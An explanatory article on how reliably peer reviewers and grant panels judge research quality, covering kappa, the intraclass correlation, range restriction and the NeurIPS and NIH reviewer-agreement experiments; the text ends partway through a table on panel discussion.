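# How reliably peer reviewers and grant panels judge research quality

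## How research is judged and what reliability measures

Peer review is the assessment of research by other researchers, usually from the same field. Journals and conferences use it to select submissions, and funders use it to decide which projects get money. Reviewers of the same work often disagree. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, found 84 studies of how much they disagree for journals alone, published between 1966 and 2008. AI agents have now begun to do research too, including research on how to make AI systems behave as intended, so how reliably research can be judged matters for their work as well.

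### From submission to decision

A manuscript sent to a journal goes to an editor, usually a researcher in the field, who may reject it at once or ask two or three other researchers for written opinions. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper but stay anonymous. In double-blind review, neither side knows the other's name. Each reviewer works alone and sends back comments with a recommendation, typically to accept, revise or reject. The editor makes the decision and does not have to follow the majority view, which may not exist if there are only two reviewers.

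Machine learning researchers publish much of their work through conferences, which judge thousands of papers against a single deadline. One of the largest is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track, 20,518 reviewers, and 1,663 area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers. FAccT (2025), a smaller interdisciplinary conference, likens its area chairs to acting editors of a journal, and the comparison fits NeurIPS fairly well too.

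NeurIPS (2026) describes its review process in the *Main Track Handbook*. Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign papers partly based on those bids. Each reviewer scores a paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, then gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The overall scale has no neutral score, since 3 is a borderline reject and 4 a borderline accept. The area chair reads the reviews and the paper, then writes a first meta-review that briefly states what the authors would have to address for the paper to be accepted. The authors reply, everyone discusses the paper, and the area chair recommends a decision. Senior area chairs and then the programme chairs review the recommendations to keep standards similar across area chairs.

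NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of its 2025 submissions, or 24.52%, about the same share as in earlier years. Reviewers do not have to aim for that figure, and NeurIPS tells them they may accept or reject every paper they are assigned. The pressure to stay near it arises among the chairs above them. In *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience*, an area chair who blogs as leimao describes recommending a paper that every reviewer had scored 4 or 5. He then learned that its scores were below the average for papers recommended that year, so he would have to argue for it with the senior area chairs. The programme chairs say that venue space played a negligible part and that the rate results from chairs keeping to the standard of previous years, which would make it more a customary target than a quota.

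Grant review has the most elaborate procedure. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, at least three members of a panel write critiques of each proposal and score it from 1 (best) to 9, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The panel then meets, normally to discuss only the half of the proposals with the better preliminary scores. To clear a backlog, NIH has cut that to about a third through its October 2026 funding round, according to its *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026). After the discussion, every panel member enters a score, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages the scores. Many proposals also get a percentile, which ranks them against the others that the same panel reviewed at its last three meetings.

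A funding line is the point in such a ranking below which proposals get no money. For years, many NIH institutes published one, called a "payline", and funded nearly every proposal above it. NIH abandoned the practice in January 2026, and its staff now weigh the reviews alongside the agency's priorities and budget. In August it proposed to stop releasing the final scores, even to its own staff, who would see only whether a proposal was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". One reason NIH gives is that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability".

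In all of these settings, reviewers judge alone before anyone combines their judgments. Most measurements of agreement use the scores from before any discussion, because a panel member who has heard the others speak is no longer giving an independent opinion. When a cut-off turns scores into a yes or a no, an error of half a point can change the decision on a proposal near the cut-off but not on one far from it.

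### Agreement is not accuracy

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent reviewers give the same work the same rating. Validity is the degree to which a rating reflects the quality it is meant to measure. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, a paper on medical statistics, distinguishes the two by whether a rater is compared with a gold standard (validity) or with another rater (reliability).

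There is no gold standard for research quality against which to check reviewers' scores. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, treat the quality of a proposal as a hidden variable and each reviewer's score as an imperfect indicator of it. Citations and later publications are the usual stand-ins for quality, but critics object that they miss novelty and rigour. Measuring reliability requires only a second reviewer, which largely explains why there is so much more data on reliability than on whether scores reflect quality.

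Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, as when three of them admire a paper whose central result rests on a bug in code that none of them ran. They can also disagree while each is right about the part they can see. A statistician may score a paper low for its weak analysis, for example, while a clinician scores it high for asking a question that matters to patients. Some writers on peer review therefore distrust agreement. Bornmann and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar, who saw too much agreement as a sign that an editor has picked redundant reviewers, and Liv Langfeldt, who argues that disagreement on a panel may show that it covers a wide range of views on what good research is.

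Some have called low reliability the most damning evidence against peer review, but how much it matters depends largely on how the reviewers were chosen. If an editor always sends a paper to one statistician and one clinician and reads both reports, their disagreement does little harm, because another pair chosen the same way would probably disagree along the same lines and lead the editor to the same decision. If the editor uses whichever two people are free, the paper might go to two statisticians one time and two clinicians the next, so the outcome depends on chance. Anyone defending disagreement between reviewers therefore has to show that someone deliberately chose them for their different expertise.

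### Noise and shared error

Suppose a paper deserves a 4 on the six-point NeurIPS scale and gets a 2, a 3 and a 4. The scores may differ because one reviewer was tired and another generous. Their average is also one point too low, perhaps because the topic is out of fashion and everybody in the field marks such papers down a little.

Suppose a paper deserves a 4, but reviewers' ratings scatter around 3. The scatter is noise, which is error that differs at random between reviewers and shrinks when their ratings are averaged. The one-point gap is shared error, which shifts most reviewers' ratings in the same direction and remains after averaging. The average rating from thirty reviewers would be very close to 3, still about a point too low.

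Conference organisers are aware of both noise and shared error. The 2025 programme chairs attribute noise to rapid growth, which forced them to recruit less experienced reviewers and to send papers on new topics to people who did not know those topics well. To address shared error, NeurIPS instructs its area chairs to counter biases they see in the reviews, because unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment.

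It is not always obvious whether reviewers' errors are random or shared. The chairs also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a long exchange with authors, while staying silent or critical in private. NeurIPS calls this a new source of noise, which is accurate if it affects only scattered individual reviewers. But if a persistent author wears down all the reviewers of a paper, their scores will all be too high, and averaging will not remove the error.

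### Kappa, for yes-or-no verdicts

Two reviewers who mostly say no will agree often even if neither has read the papers. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that removes the part chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take an invented case in which two reviewers each judge the same 100 papers and each accept 25 of them.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
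|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **A rejects** | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 60 = 70 papers, so observed agreement is 0.70, which sounds respectable. For chance agreement, imagine that each reviewer hands out the same number of acceptances blindly. Both would then accept a given paper with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and both would reject it with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which together make 0.625. So

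kappa = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.075 / 0.375 = 0.20

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. This pair's kappa is 0.2. Most of the agreement in the table is on rejections. Of the 25 papers that A would accept, B would accept only 10, compared with about 6 if B had chosen at random.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes how kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one verdict dominates, as rejection does at any selective venue. If the same two reviewers each accepted 50 papers and again agreed on 70, 35 of them acceptances, chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would double to 0.40. A kappa from a journal that rejects nine papers in ten is therefore hard to compare with one from a journal that rejects half. Some critics go further and reject the assumption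 that raters guess, since two reviewers may both turn down most papers because most papers are weak.

### The intraclass correlation, for scores

Kappa in this form suits verdicts. For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the works and not between the reviewers. The simplest model behind it, which Erosheva and colleagues use, builds each score from an overall average, plus an amount that belongs to the work, plus an error that belongs to the individual rating. Write B for the variance between works and W for the variance of the errors. Then

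ICC = B / (B + W)

Under this model, the ICC is also the correlation between the scores of two reviewers who rate the same works. The model has no separate term for a reviewer's habitual harshness, so W includes it with the rest of the error.

Bornmann and colleagues pooled studies of journal review and found an average reliability of 0.34. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, B is then 0.34 and W is 0.66. If the scores also follow a bell curve, two reviewers of the same paper will differ by about 0.9 points on average, only slightly less than the average difference of about 1.1 points between reviewers of two randomly chosen papers.

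B depends on which works are reviewed. The stronger proposals differ less from one another than the full set does, so B is smaller when only those are included. If B falls from 0.34 to 0.17 while the reviewers err as much as before, the ICC drops to about 0.20. Statisticians call this fall in a measured correlation range restriction. It happens when a study covers only a narrow band of works, such as funded proposals.

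The other property is that errors shared by all reviewers count as differences in quality. If every reviewer marks down an unfashionable paper, its scores all fall together, so a prejudice held by the whole field increases B and raises the ICC.

### What averaging buys

Few venues decide on one score. If a committee averages the ratings of k reviewers and their errors are independent, the error variance falls from W to W/k, while B stays where it was. Put W/k in place of W in the ICC, write r for the reliability of a single rating, and the result is the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability R of the average:

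R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.34 and three reviewers,

R = (3 × 0.34) / (1 + 2 × 0.34) = 1.02 / 1.68 ≈ 0.61

which is the correlation to expect between the average of these three reviewers and the average of three fresh ones. More reviewers help, by less and less:

| Reviewers (k) | Reliability of their average (R) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
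| 18 | 0.90 |

Solving the formula for k gives the number of reviewers needed to reach a chosen reliability R, k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)). For R = 0.9, k is 17.5, which rounds up to 18 reviewers. If r were the same at NeurIPS, reaching that reliability for every paper submitted in 2025 would have required about 388,000 reviews, or 19 for each reviewer on the list.

The gap between r and R also causes confusion when people quote these figures. Erosheva and colleagues use a rule of thumb from the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti, under which reliability below 0.4 is poor and reliability between 0.6 and 0.74 is good. By this rule, the same reviewers' reliability is poor for a single rating (0.34) but good for the average of three (0.61). Both labels are correct, so a reliability figure means little unless one knows how many reviewers' ratings were averaged.

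All of this assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If reviewers share an error, R still rises towards 1 as more are added, but the score they converge on includes that error.

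## How often reviewers of the same work agree

### Journal manuscripts

The average reliability of 0.34 for journal reviews comes from the first meta-analysis on the subject. Bornmann and colleagues found 48 usable studies, which contained 70 reliability coefficients and covered 19,443 manuscripts. The 0.34 is the mean ICC for numerical ratings, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.40. The mean of the 26 coefficients reported as kappas was 0.17, slightly below the 0.20 of the invented pair of reviewers who agreed on 70 papers in 100.

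The pooled ICC depends on how one treats differences between the studies. A model that assumes every study measured the same true reliability gives large studies much more weight than small ones, and the mean falls to 0.23. But the coefficients varied far more than sampling error would explain. A model that lets the true reliability differ from study to study gives 0.34, now the figure people quote.

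Larger studies also found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that reliability falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500, and the number of manuscripts alone accounts for nearly half of the variation between studies. They attribute this to publication bias, with small studies more likely to be published if they find high agreement. If so, 0.34 is probably too high, and they advise readers to give less credence to studies that report high agreement. Another possible explanation is that the largest samples come from journals with a wider mix of topics and reviewers, but the high figures would still be a poor guide to journals in general.

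Most of the other factors Bornmann and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on agreement, including the decade and whether reviewers read abstracts or full papers. Agreement was no higher in the natural sciences than in the social sciences. They cite the sociologist Stephen Cole, who argued that every field lacks consensus at its research frontier, where new manuscripts come from. They also found no effect of double-blind review, but that result is weak because only three of their 44 numerical coefficients came from journals known to use it.

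### Proposals that had already won funding

The lowest agreement figure for grants comes from Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated NIH's procedure with 43 oncology researchers in four panels and 25 real applications. NIH had funded 16 of these on first submission and the other nine after revision and resubmission. The reviewers wrote critiques in the usual format and rated their assigned applications from 1 to 9. Most reviewers rated two, for a total of 83 ratings.

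The estimated intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0, with a confidence interval reaching 0.14. An ICC of 0 means that two ratings of the same application differ as much, on average, as two ratings of different applications.

Pier and colleagues then counted the strengths and weaknesses that each reviewer listed in the written critiques. Reviewers of the same application did not agree on these either, and they converted counts into scores differently. One reviewer might list five weaknesses and give a 2, while another might list five and give a 4. Pier told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer applied their own standard consistently. Part of the mismatch may arise because a simple count treats a fatal design flaw the same as a missing detail. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that discussion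 brought the members of each panel closer together but left separate panels further apart.

The researchers concluded that the result of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed, but acknowledged that they could not say whether this held for the whole pool of applications. At least one later article was less careful, citing the study to support the view that peer review is completely arbitrary.

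### What happens when the weak proposals are missing

NIH eventually funded all 25 applications, and a sample of only funded applications can make reviewers seem less reliable than they are. Erosheva and colleagues demonstrated this effect with two sets of real scores that included both weak and strong proposals. One set covered 2,076 NIH applications from 2014 to 2016, and the other covered 72 applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) reviewed for a biomedical research programme. With every application included, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34 at NIH and 0.37 at AIBS. The reliability of three reviewers' average score was 0.61 at NIH and 0.64 at AIBS.

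They then ranked the applications by average score, removed the worst and recalculated reliability, which fell as they removed more. The estimate was exactly zero once fewer than 69% of the NIH applications remained, and the AIBS estimate reached zero when about 74% remained. They estimated that the applications Pier and colleagues used were in roughly the top 18%.

The standard method of estimating the ICC adds a second problem. It compares the variation between proposals' average scores with the variation among individual scores for the same proposal, and it returns zero whenever the first is too small relative to the second. With only three reviews per proposal, that can easily happen by chance. In an example that Erosheva and colleagues give with values from the AIBS data, the true ICC is about 0.04, but the estimate is zero if the variation between proposals' averages in a sample is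 just one standard deviation below its expected value.

The demonstration exaggerates the effect, however, because Erosheva and colleagues selected the top proposals by the same scores they used to calculate reliability. This keeps mediocre proposals that got three lucky scores and drops good ones that got three unlucky scores, so the remaining averages are close together even if the proposals differ in quality. Pier and colleagues avoided this problem by having fresh reviewers score proposals that other people had selected.

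To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that quality and errors both follow a bell curve, with a variance of 0.34 between proposals and an error variance of 0.66, as in the full NIH data. Suppose also that a funder picks the top 18% and new reviewers score those proposals.

| How the funder picks the top 18% | Variance between the proposals picked | ICC for fresh reviewers |
|---|---|---|
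| No selection | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| By the average of three reviewers' scores | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| By true quality, without error | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The confidence interval that Pier and colleagues reported includes an ICC of 0.10 but not 0.21. Range restriction therefore explains much, but perhaps not all, of their result.

The same objection applies to other studies. Erosheva and colleagues list two analyses of proposals to the Australian Research Council that found single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.15 and 0.17, but neither analysis included the weakest 22% of proposals. The objection is much weaker for studies that cover every proposal a funder received.

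A result of zero among funded proposals suggests that reviewers can barely rank strong proposals, though they may still be able to tell strong ones from weak ones. A funder with money for only one proposal in five has to rank the strong ones. *Further evidence* supports the same conclusion.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* studied AIBS-style scores from 1 (best) to 5. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35% of the top ones. Chance explains part of this gap, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones.

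### A wider range of proposals

A larger experiment at NIH included rejected proposals. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used the reviews of 412 scientists who each read three of 48 NIH proposals. Each proposal had 21 to 30 reviewers, far more than in ordinary review. NIH had funded half of the proposals on first submission and rejected the other half. The rejected proposals had mostly received middling scores, averaging 3.9 on the nine-point scale compared with 1.9 for the funded ones, and NIH panels had not discussed four of them.

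Forscher and colleagues estimate that the average of three reviewers' overall impact scores, the scores that matter most at NIH, has a reliability of only 0.2. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, both figures correspond to a reliability of about 0.08 for one reviewer, and reaching 0.75 would take 36 reviewers.

The sample still lacks the weakest proposals. NIH releases information only about projects it has funded, so the researchers had to ask funded scientists for their earlier, rejected versions, and every proposal in the study was eventually funded in some form. But range restriction can hardly explain the whole difference between 0.34 and 0.08. If the reviewers erred as much as those in the full NIH data, the variance between proposals would have to fall from 0.34 to about 0.055 to produce an agreement of 0.08. In the calculation above, even a perfect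 choice of the top 18% leaves a variance of 0.07, and this sample included proposals well below the top 18%.

The setting probably lowered agreement too. The reviewers were taking part in a study, so no panel would question their scores. The researchers had also replaced the applicants' names with invented ones, because the experiment was originally a test for racial and gender bias. Reviewers therefore couldn't draw on the applicants' reputations, which may help real reviewers agree. But all 412 acted as primary reviewers, who carry the most responsibility for a proposal, and Forscher and colleagues think this may have made their estimate of agreement too high.

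The most recent large study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from real decisions by four Norwegian funders. The researchers registered their questions and methods before the analysis, which covered 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications after exclusions. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 at the Foundation Dam, a health charity, to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. The average scores the funders used had reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65, and reaching 0.75 would take between 8 and 14 reviewers per application.

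| Works reviewed | Study | One reviewer | Average of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts | Bornmann and colleagues | 0.34 | |
| AIBS applications, full range | Erosheva and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.64 (3 reviewers) |
| NIH applications, full range | Erosheva and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.61 (3 reviewers) |
| Applications to four Norwegian funders | Hesselberg and colleagues | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3.5 to 4.7 reviewers) |
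| NIH applications, half of them rejected at first | Forscher and colleagues | about 0.08 | 0.2 (3 reviewers) |
| NIH applications, all eventually funded | Pier and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

Excluding the two NIH experiments, single reviews have reliabilities between about 0.2 and 0.4. The full NIH figure may be slightly too high because its model doesn't adjust for differences between panels. If one panel is harsher than another, all its proposals get worse scores, and the model counts this as a difference between proposals.

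The ICC can be low even when reviewers' scores are close together. Among the Norwegian funders, Dam had the lowest ICC but also the smallest disagreement in points. On a scale from 1 to 7, a reviewer's score was on average 0.54 points from the mean for that application. The ICC was low because Dam's applications received very similar scores to one another. At the Kavli Trust, reviewers' scores were on average one point from the mean, but the ICC was higher, at 0.26, because the scores covered much more of the scale.

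This may also explain a result that seems to contradict the rest. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found high agreement, even before discussion, among experts reviewing proposals for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and training networks. They suggest that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. Hesselberg and colleagues describe the study as measuring distance from the mean, as theirs did. When almost every proposal scores well, reviewers will be close together on that measure whether or not they can tell which proposals are better.

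### Why reviewers differ

Most studies of agreement have compared scores without examining the reasons for them, as Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*. Forscher and colleagues found that some reviewers were consistently harsher than others in their average scores, but these differences were small compared with the variation that neither the proposal nor the reviewer's general habits explained.

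Severity mattered even less in Norway, where Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual strictness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Their reviewers had contributed an average of 22 reviews each to the analysis, so they may have had time to learn a funder's usual standard. The scientists in the American experiment had scored three proposals each, so severity could well matter more there.

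Reviewers can also see the same merits and faults but weigh them differently. Suppose two NIH reviewers both give a proposal a 1 for significance and a 5 for its approach. If the first gives the approach 70% of the weight, the overall score is 3.8. If the second gives significance 70%, it is 2.2. This 1.6-point difference comes entirely from the weighting, and it can easily decide whether the proposal is funded. Pier and colleagues found that reviewers had no common way of turning weaknesses into scores, which fits this explanation.

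Agreement also varies by criterion. In the experiment with 412 scientists, reviewers agreed most about the investigator, but the average of three scores still had a reliability of only about 0.3. Scores for significance would have to be averaged over at least 17 reviewers to reach 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judged investigators by counting publications and earlier grants, which almost anyone can do with the same result. Counting raises agreement whether or not a long publication list makes for a good project, and any errors it causes would tend to be in the same direction for all reviewers.

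Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Specialists may notice problems of method that informed people disagree about, or funders may send them the hardest applications. The study of reviewer expertise also found slightly larger gaps between the scores of pairs with more expertise. Reviewers who had a more thorough role in the assessment disagreed about 6% less, which suggests that time and effort help more than specialist knowledge does.

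Most of the remaining disagreement comes from how particular reviewers react to particular applications. Hesselberg and colleagues divide it into two parts, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Pattern noise comes from a reviewer's lasting quirks, such as a dislike of qualitative research, which affect some applications and not others. Occasion noise is the difference between the scores that one person would give the same application on two days. Separating them would require reviewers to score an application twice without remembering their first score, which funders have little reason to ask for.

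### When disagreement is useful

The result for specialists supports the view that reviewers often disagree because they know different things. How much that knowledge helps depends on how the reviews are used. A panel that reads a statistician's objection can discuss whether it is serious enough to reject the project. AIBS held no panel discussion, and the average of three scores largely determined which projects were funded. A statistician who found a fatal error could therefore only lower the average, and high scores from the other two reviewers might still get the project funded.

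Differences in what reviewers know also do little to justify inconsistent use of a rating scale. If two reviewers find equally serious faults but one gives a 2 and the other a 4, the funder learns nothing about the proposal from the gap. Hesselberg and colleagues apply a stricter test, under which the process is unreliable if another plausible set of reviewers would have reversed the decision, however good each reviewer's reasons were.

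## How much of a committee's decision is chance

The most direct way to find out whether other reviewers would have reversed a decision is to have a second committee judge the same submissions. As with kappa, the results need to be compared with what chance would produce. If two committees each accept a share p of the submissions at random, they will disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of them, and the second will reject a share 1 − p of the papers the first accepted. At an acceptance rate of 25%, those figures are 37.5% and 75%.

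### Grant proposals judged again

In an early experiment, reported in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon took 150 proposals on which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded half of them. The researchers had about four new reviewers rate each proposal by post, as NSF's own reviewers had done.

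*Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) describes how Cole, Cole and Simon ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, first by the original reviewers' average rating and then by the new reviewers' average. They counted a proposal as a reversal if it was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. About 25% of the proposals were reversals, compared with the 50% that coin tosses would have produced. They concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on "the luck of the reviewer draw".

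Harnad correctly objected that the reversals only restate the correlations between the two sets of averages, which were between 0.60 and 0.66. If ratings follow a bell curve, these correlations imply that 27 to 30% of proposals will be in the top half of one set and the bottom half of the other. By the Spearman-Brown formula, they also correspond to a reliability of about 0.3 for a single reviewer, which is typical.

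He also pointed out that NSF's programme officers read the reviewers' comments and did not simply follow the average score, and that in economics a panel also advised them. The experiment repeated the reviews but not the officers' decisions. Harnad also objected to calling reasoned disagreement between experts "luck", but an applicant's result still depended on which four experts NSF happened to ask.

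Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated the role of chance without a second panel. They used the scores that 45 panels of Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council gave to 2,705 proposals in 2009. Each panel had 7 to 13 members, and the council funded proposals whose average score was above a funding line. To imitate slightly different panels, the researchers repeatedly redrew scores at random from the real ones, so that one member's score might count twice and another's not at all. They then checked which proposals were above the line each time.

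9% of proposals were above the funding line in every draw, 61% were never above it, and 29% were above it in some draws but not in others. If the council had drawn lots over and over, every proposal would have ended up in that last group. Of the 620 proposals the council funded, 59% fell below the line in at least one draw.

The 59% includes every proposal that missed out on funding in even one redraw, so it can overstate the share of grants that would change hands on a rerun. On the other hand, the panel members had heard the same discussion before scoring, so redrawing their scores leaves out the effect of a different discussion. Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to differ more than their redrawn ones did, and proposed an experiment to test this.

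### Two committees at NeurIPS

In a 2014 experiment, the NeurIPS programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, divided the reviewers into two committees and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. Four of these papers dropped out. The committees disagreed about 43 of the remaining 166, or 25.9% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

The chairs had expected nearly as much disagreement. Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20% beforehand, and the median guess in an online forecasting poll was about 30%. The same data also showed that each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and this figure caused the stir. It meant that a rerun would have replaced about half of the conference programme.

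In 2021 a new set of chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to a random 10% of submissions, then split these people at random into two committees for each paper. Neither committee knew that the other existed. The chairs told the submitting authors about the two committees just before sending them their reviews, and asked them to respond to each set separately.

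| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepts | 43 | 203 |
| Both reject, or authors withdraw | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 39% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejects | 49% | 51% |
| The same, expected by chance | 74% | 77% |

The 2014 committees accepted about 26% of papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues round this to 25%, a rate at which two committees choosing at random would disagree on 37.5% of papers.

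In 2021 the committees disagreed 35% less than random ones would have, which means their Cohen's kappa was 0.35. In 2014 it was 0.33, and the reversals in the NSF experiment give 0.50. The two NeurIPS experiments show no sign that reviewing became noisier as the conference grew, although many researchers had complained that it did. The comparison is weak, though, because the 2014 sample was small. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would also have accepted between 38% and 62% of the papers accepted in 2014.

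The 2021 figures have their own problems. Some authors put most of their effort into answering the more favourable set of reviews, and for 50 papers they answered only that set. This may have made the committees disagree more, and may also explain why they accepted only 22.7% of the duplicated papers when NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of the others. However, the 580 joint rejections include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and counting these as agreements lowers the disagreement rate. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers, where chance alone would have produced 39%.

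Many of the disputed papers were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a step, and counting these near misses as agreement lowers disagreement from 23% to 16%. Random committees would also disagree less under this looser count, so the 16% should not be compared with their 35%. The organisers later showed some of the chairs who had handled disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of their answers the chairs called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

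The committees also disagreed about papers that were not borderline. On 24 papers, the reviewers in each committee were unanimous but the two committees reached opposite decisions. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or an earlier paper with much the same idea, and the other had missed it. NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted to accept it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, and it rejected four papers for that reason. With a single committee, each of those four would have had an even chance of going to the committee that missed the flaw.

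Better reviewers would probably not remove all of this disagreement. In a survey of authors the same year, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, even though they knew the work far better than any reviewer. Random guessing would have made them disagree half the time.

### Why selective committees are more arbitrary

Suppose two committees each average the scores of three reviewers, and both sets of averages follow a bell curve. If a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.34, the two sets of averages have a correlation of 0.61. The correlations in the NeurIPS experiments were close to this, at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021.

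Papers in one committee's top 20% score on average 1.40 standard deviations above that committee's mean. With a correlation of 0.61 between the two committees' scores, the other committee will score the same papers on average 0.61 × 1.40 = 0.85 standard deviations above its own mean. That is almost equal to its top-20% cut-off of 0.84, so about half of the papers fall below the cut-off.

The top 10% of papers in the first committee score an average of 1.75 standard deviations above the mean there, and 0.61 × 1.75 = 1.07 in the second. The cut-off for the top 10% is 1.28, so the typical paper in this group falls short in the second committee, which accepts only about 40% of them.

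| Share each committee accepts | Accepted papers the other also accepts | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 50% | 0.42 |
| 30% | 58% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 32% | 5% | 0.28 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. A stricter committee is more arbitrary only because fewer papers are clearly above its cut-off. Even a strict committee's choices are far from random, since a paper in one committee's top 10% is four times as likely as a random paper to be in the other committee's top 10%.

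With the correlation and acceptance rate from NeurIPS 2021, the same calculation gives an overlap of 51%, and the actual overlap was 49%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient. They used the area chairs' notes on which decisions could have changed, and the labels for papers chosen as talks ("orals" and "spotlights"), since most accepted papers are only posters.

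| Papers that get in | Share accepted | Accepted papers the other committee also accepts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 11% | 0.08 |
| All except posters that could move down | 16.0% | 37% | 0.25 |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 49% | 0.35 |
| Also rejected papers that could move up | 34.4% | 57% | 0.35 |

The organisers concluded that making NeurIPS much more selective would make its decisions much more arbitrary, while making it more lenient would gain little relative to chance. The figures for the hypothetical cut-offs are approximate because chairs had changed some decisions without updating the notes.

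The choice of talks was more arbitrary than the scores alone would explain. One committee picked 29 papers and the other 25, but they shared only three, compared with about seven in the bell-curve calculation. Chairs also consider whether a talk would interest a broad audience, and they may disagree about that even more than about quality. More than half of the papers that one committee chose as spotlights did not even get a poster from the other.

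In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, had two groups judge the same 140 proposals for research in the humanities and social sciences. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2026) report in *Applicants as reviewers* that a conventional panel chose 11 proposals and that the applicants, reviewing one another's proposals, chose ten. Grant schemes are often this selective. Three proposals were on both lists, whereas two random lists of those lengths would share less than one on average.

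This was not a true rerun, because the panel and the applicants worked differently. The foundation's staff had removed half of the proposals before the panel saw any, and the panel met to discuss the best of those left. The applicants reviewed proposals without meeting. They gave each proposal about ten reviews, and the foundation averaged the scores after dropping the highest and lowest.

Some of the mismatch may therefore come from lasting differences between the two methods, but chance within one method would have been enough to change much of the list. Butters and colleagues resampled the applicants' scores 500 times, much as Graves and colleagues did in Australia. On average, only 5.5 of the ten winning proposals won again, and no proposal won every time. Differences between proposals accounted for 8.9% of the variation in individual scores, about the same as in the NIH experiment with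 412 reviewers, so ten reviews per proposal were too few to identify the best 7%.

### What discussion adds

In *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues measured agreement before and after discussion in the four mock NIH panels whose written reviews showed no agreement. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as kappa but works for any number of raters.

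| | Within a panel | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
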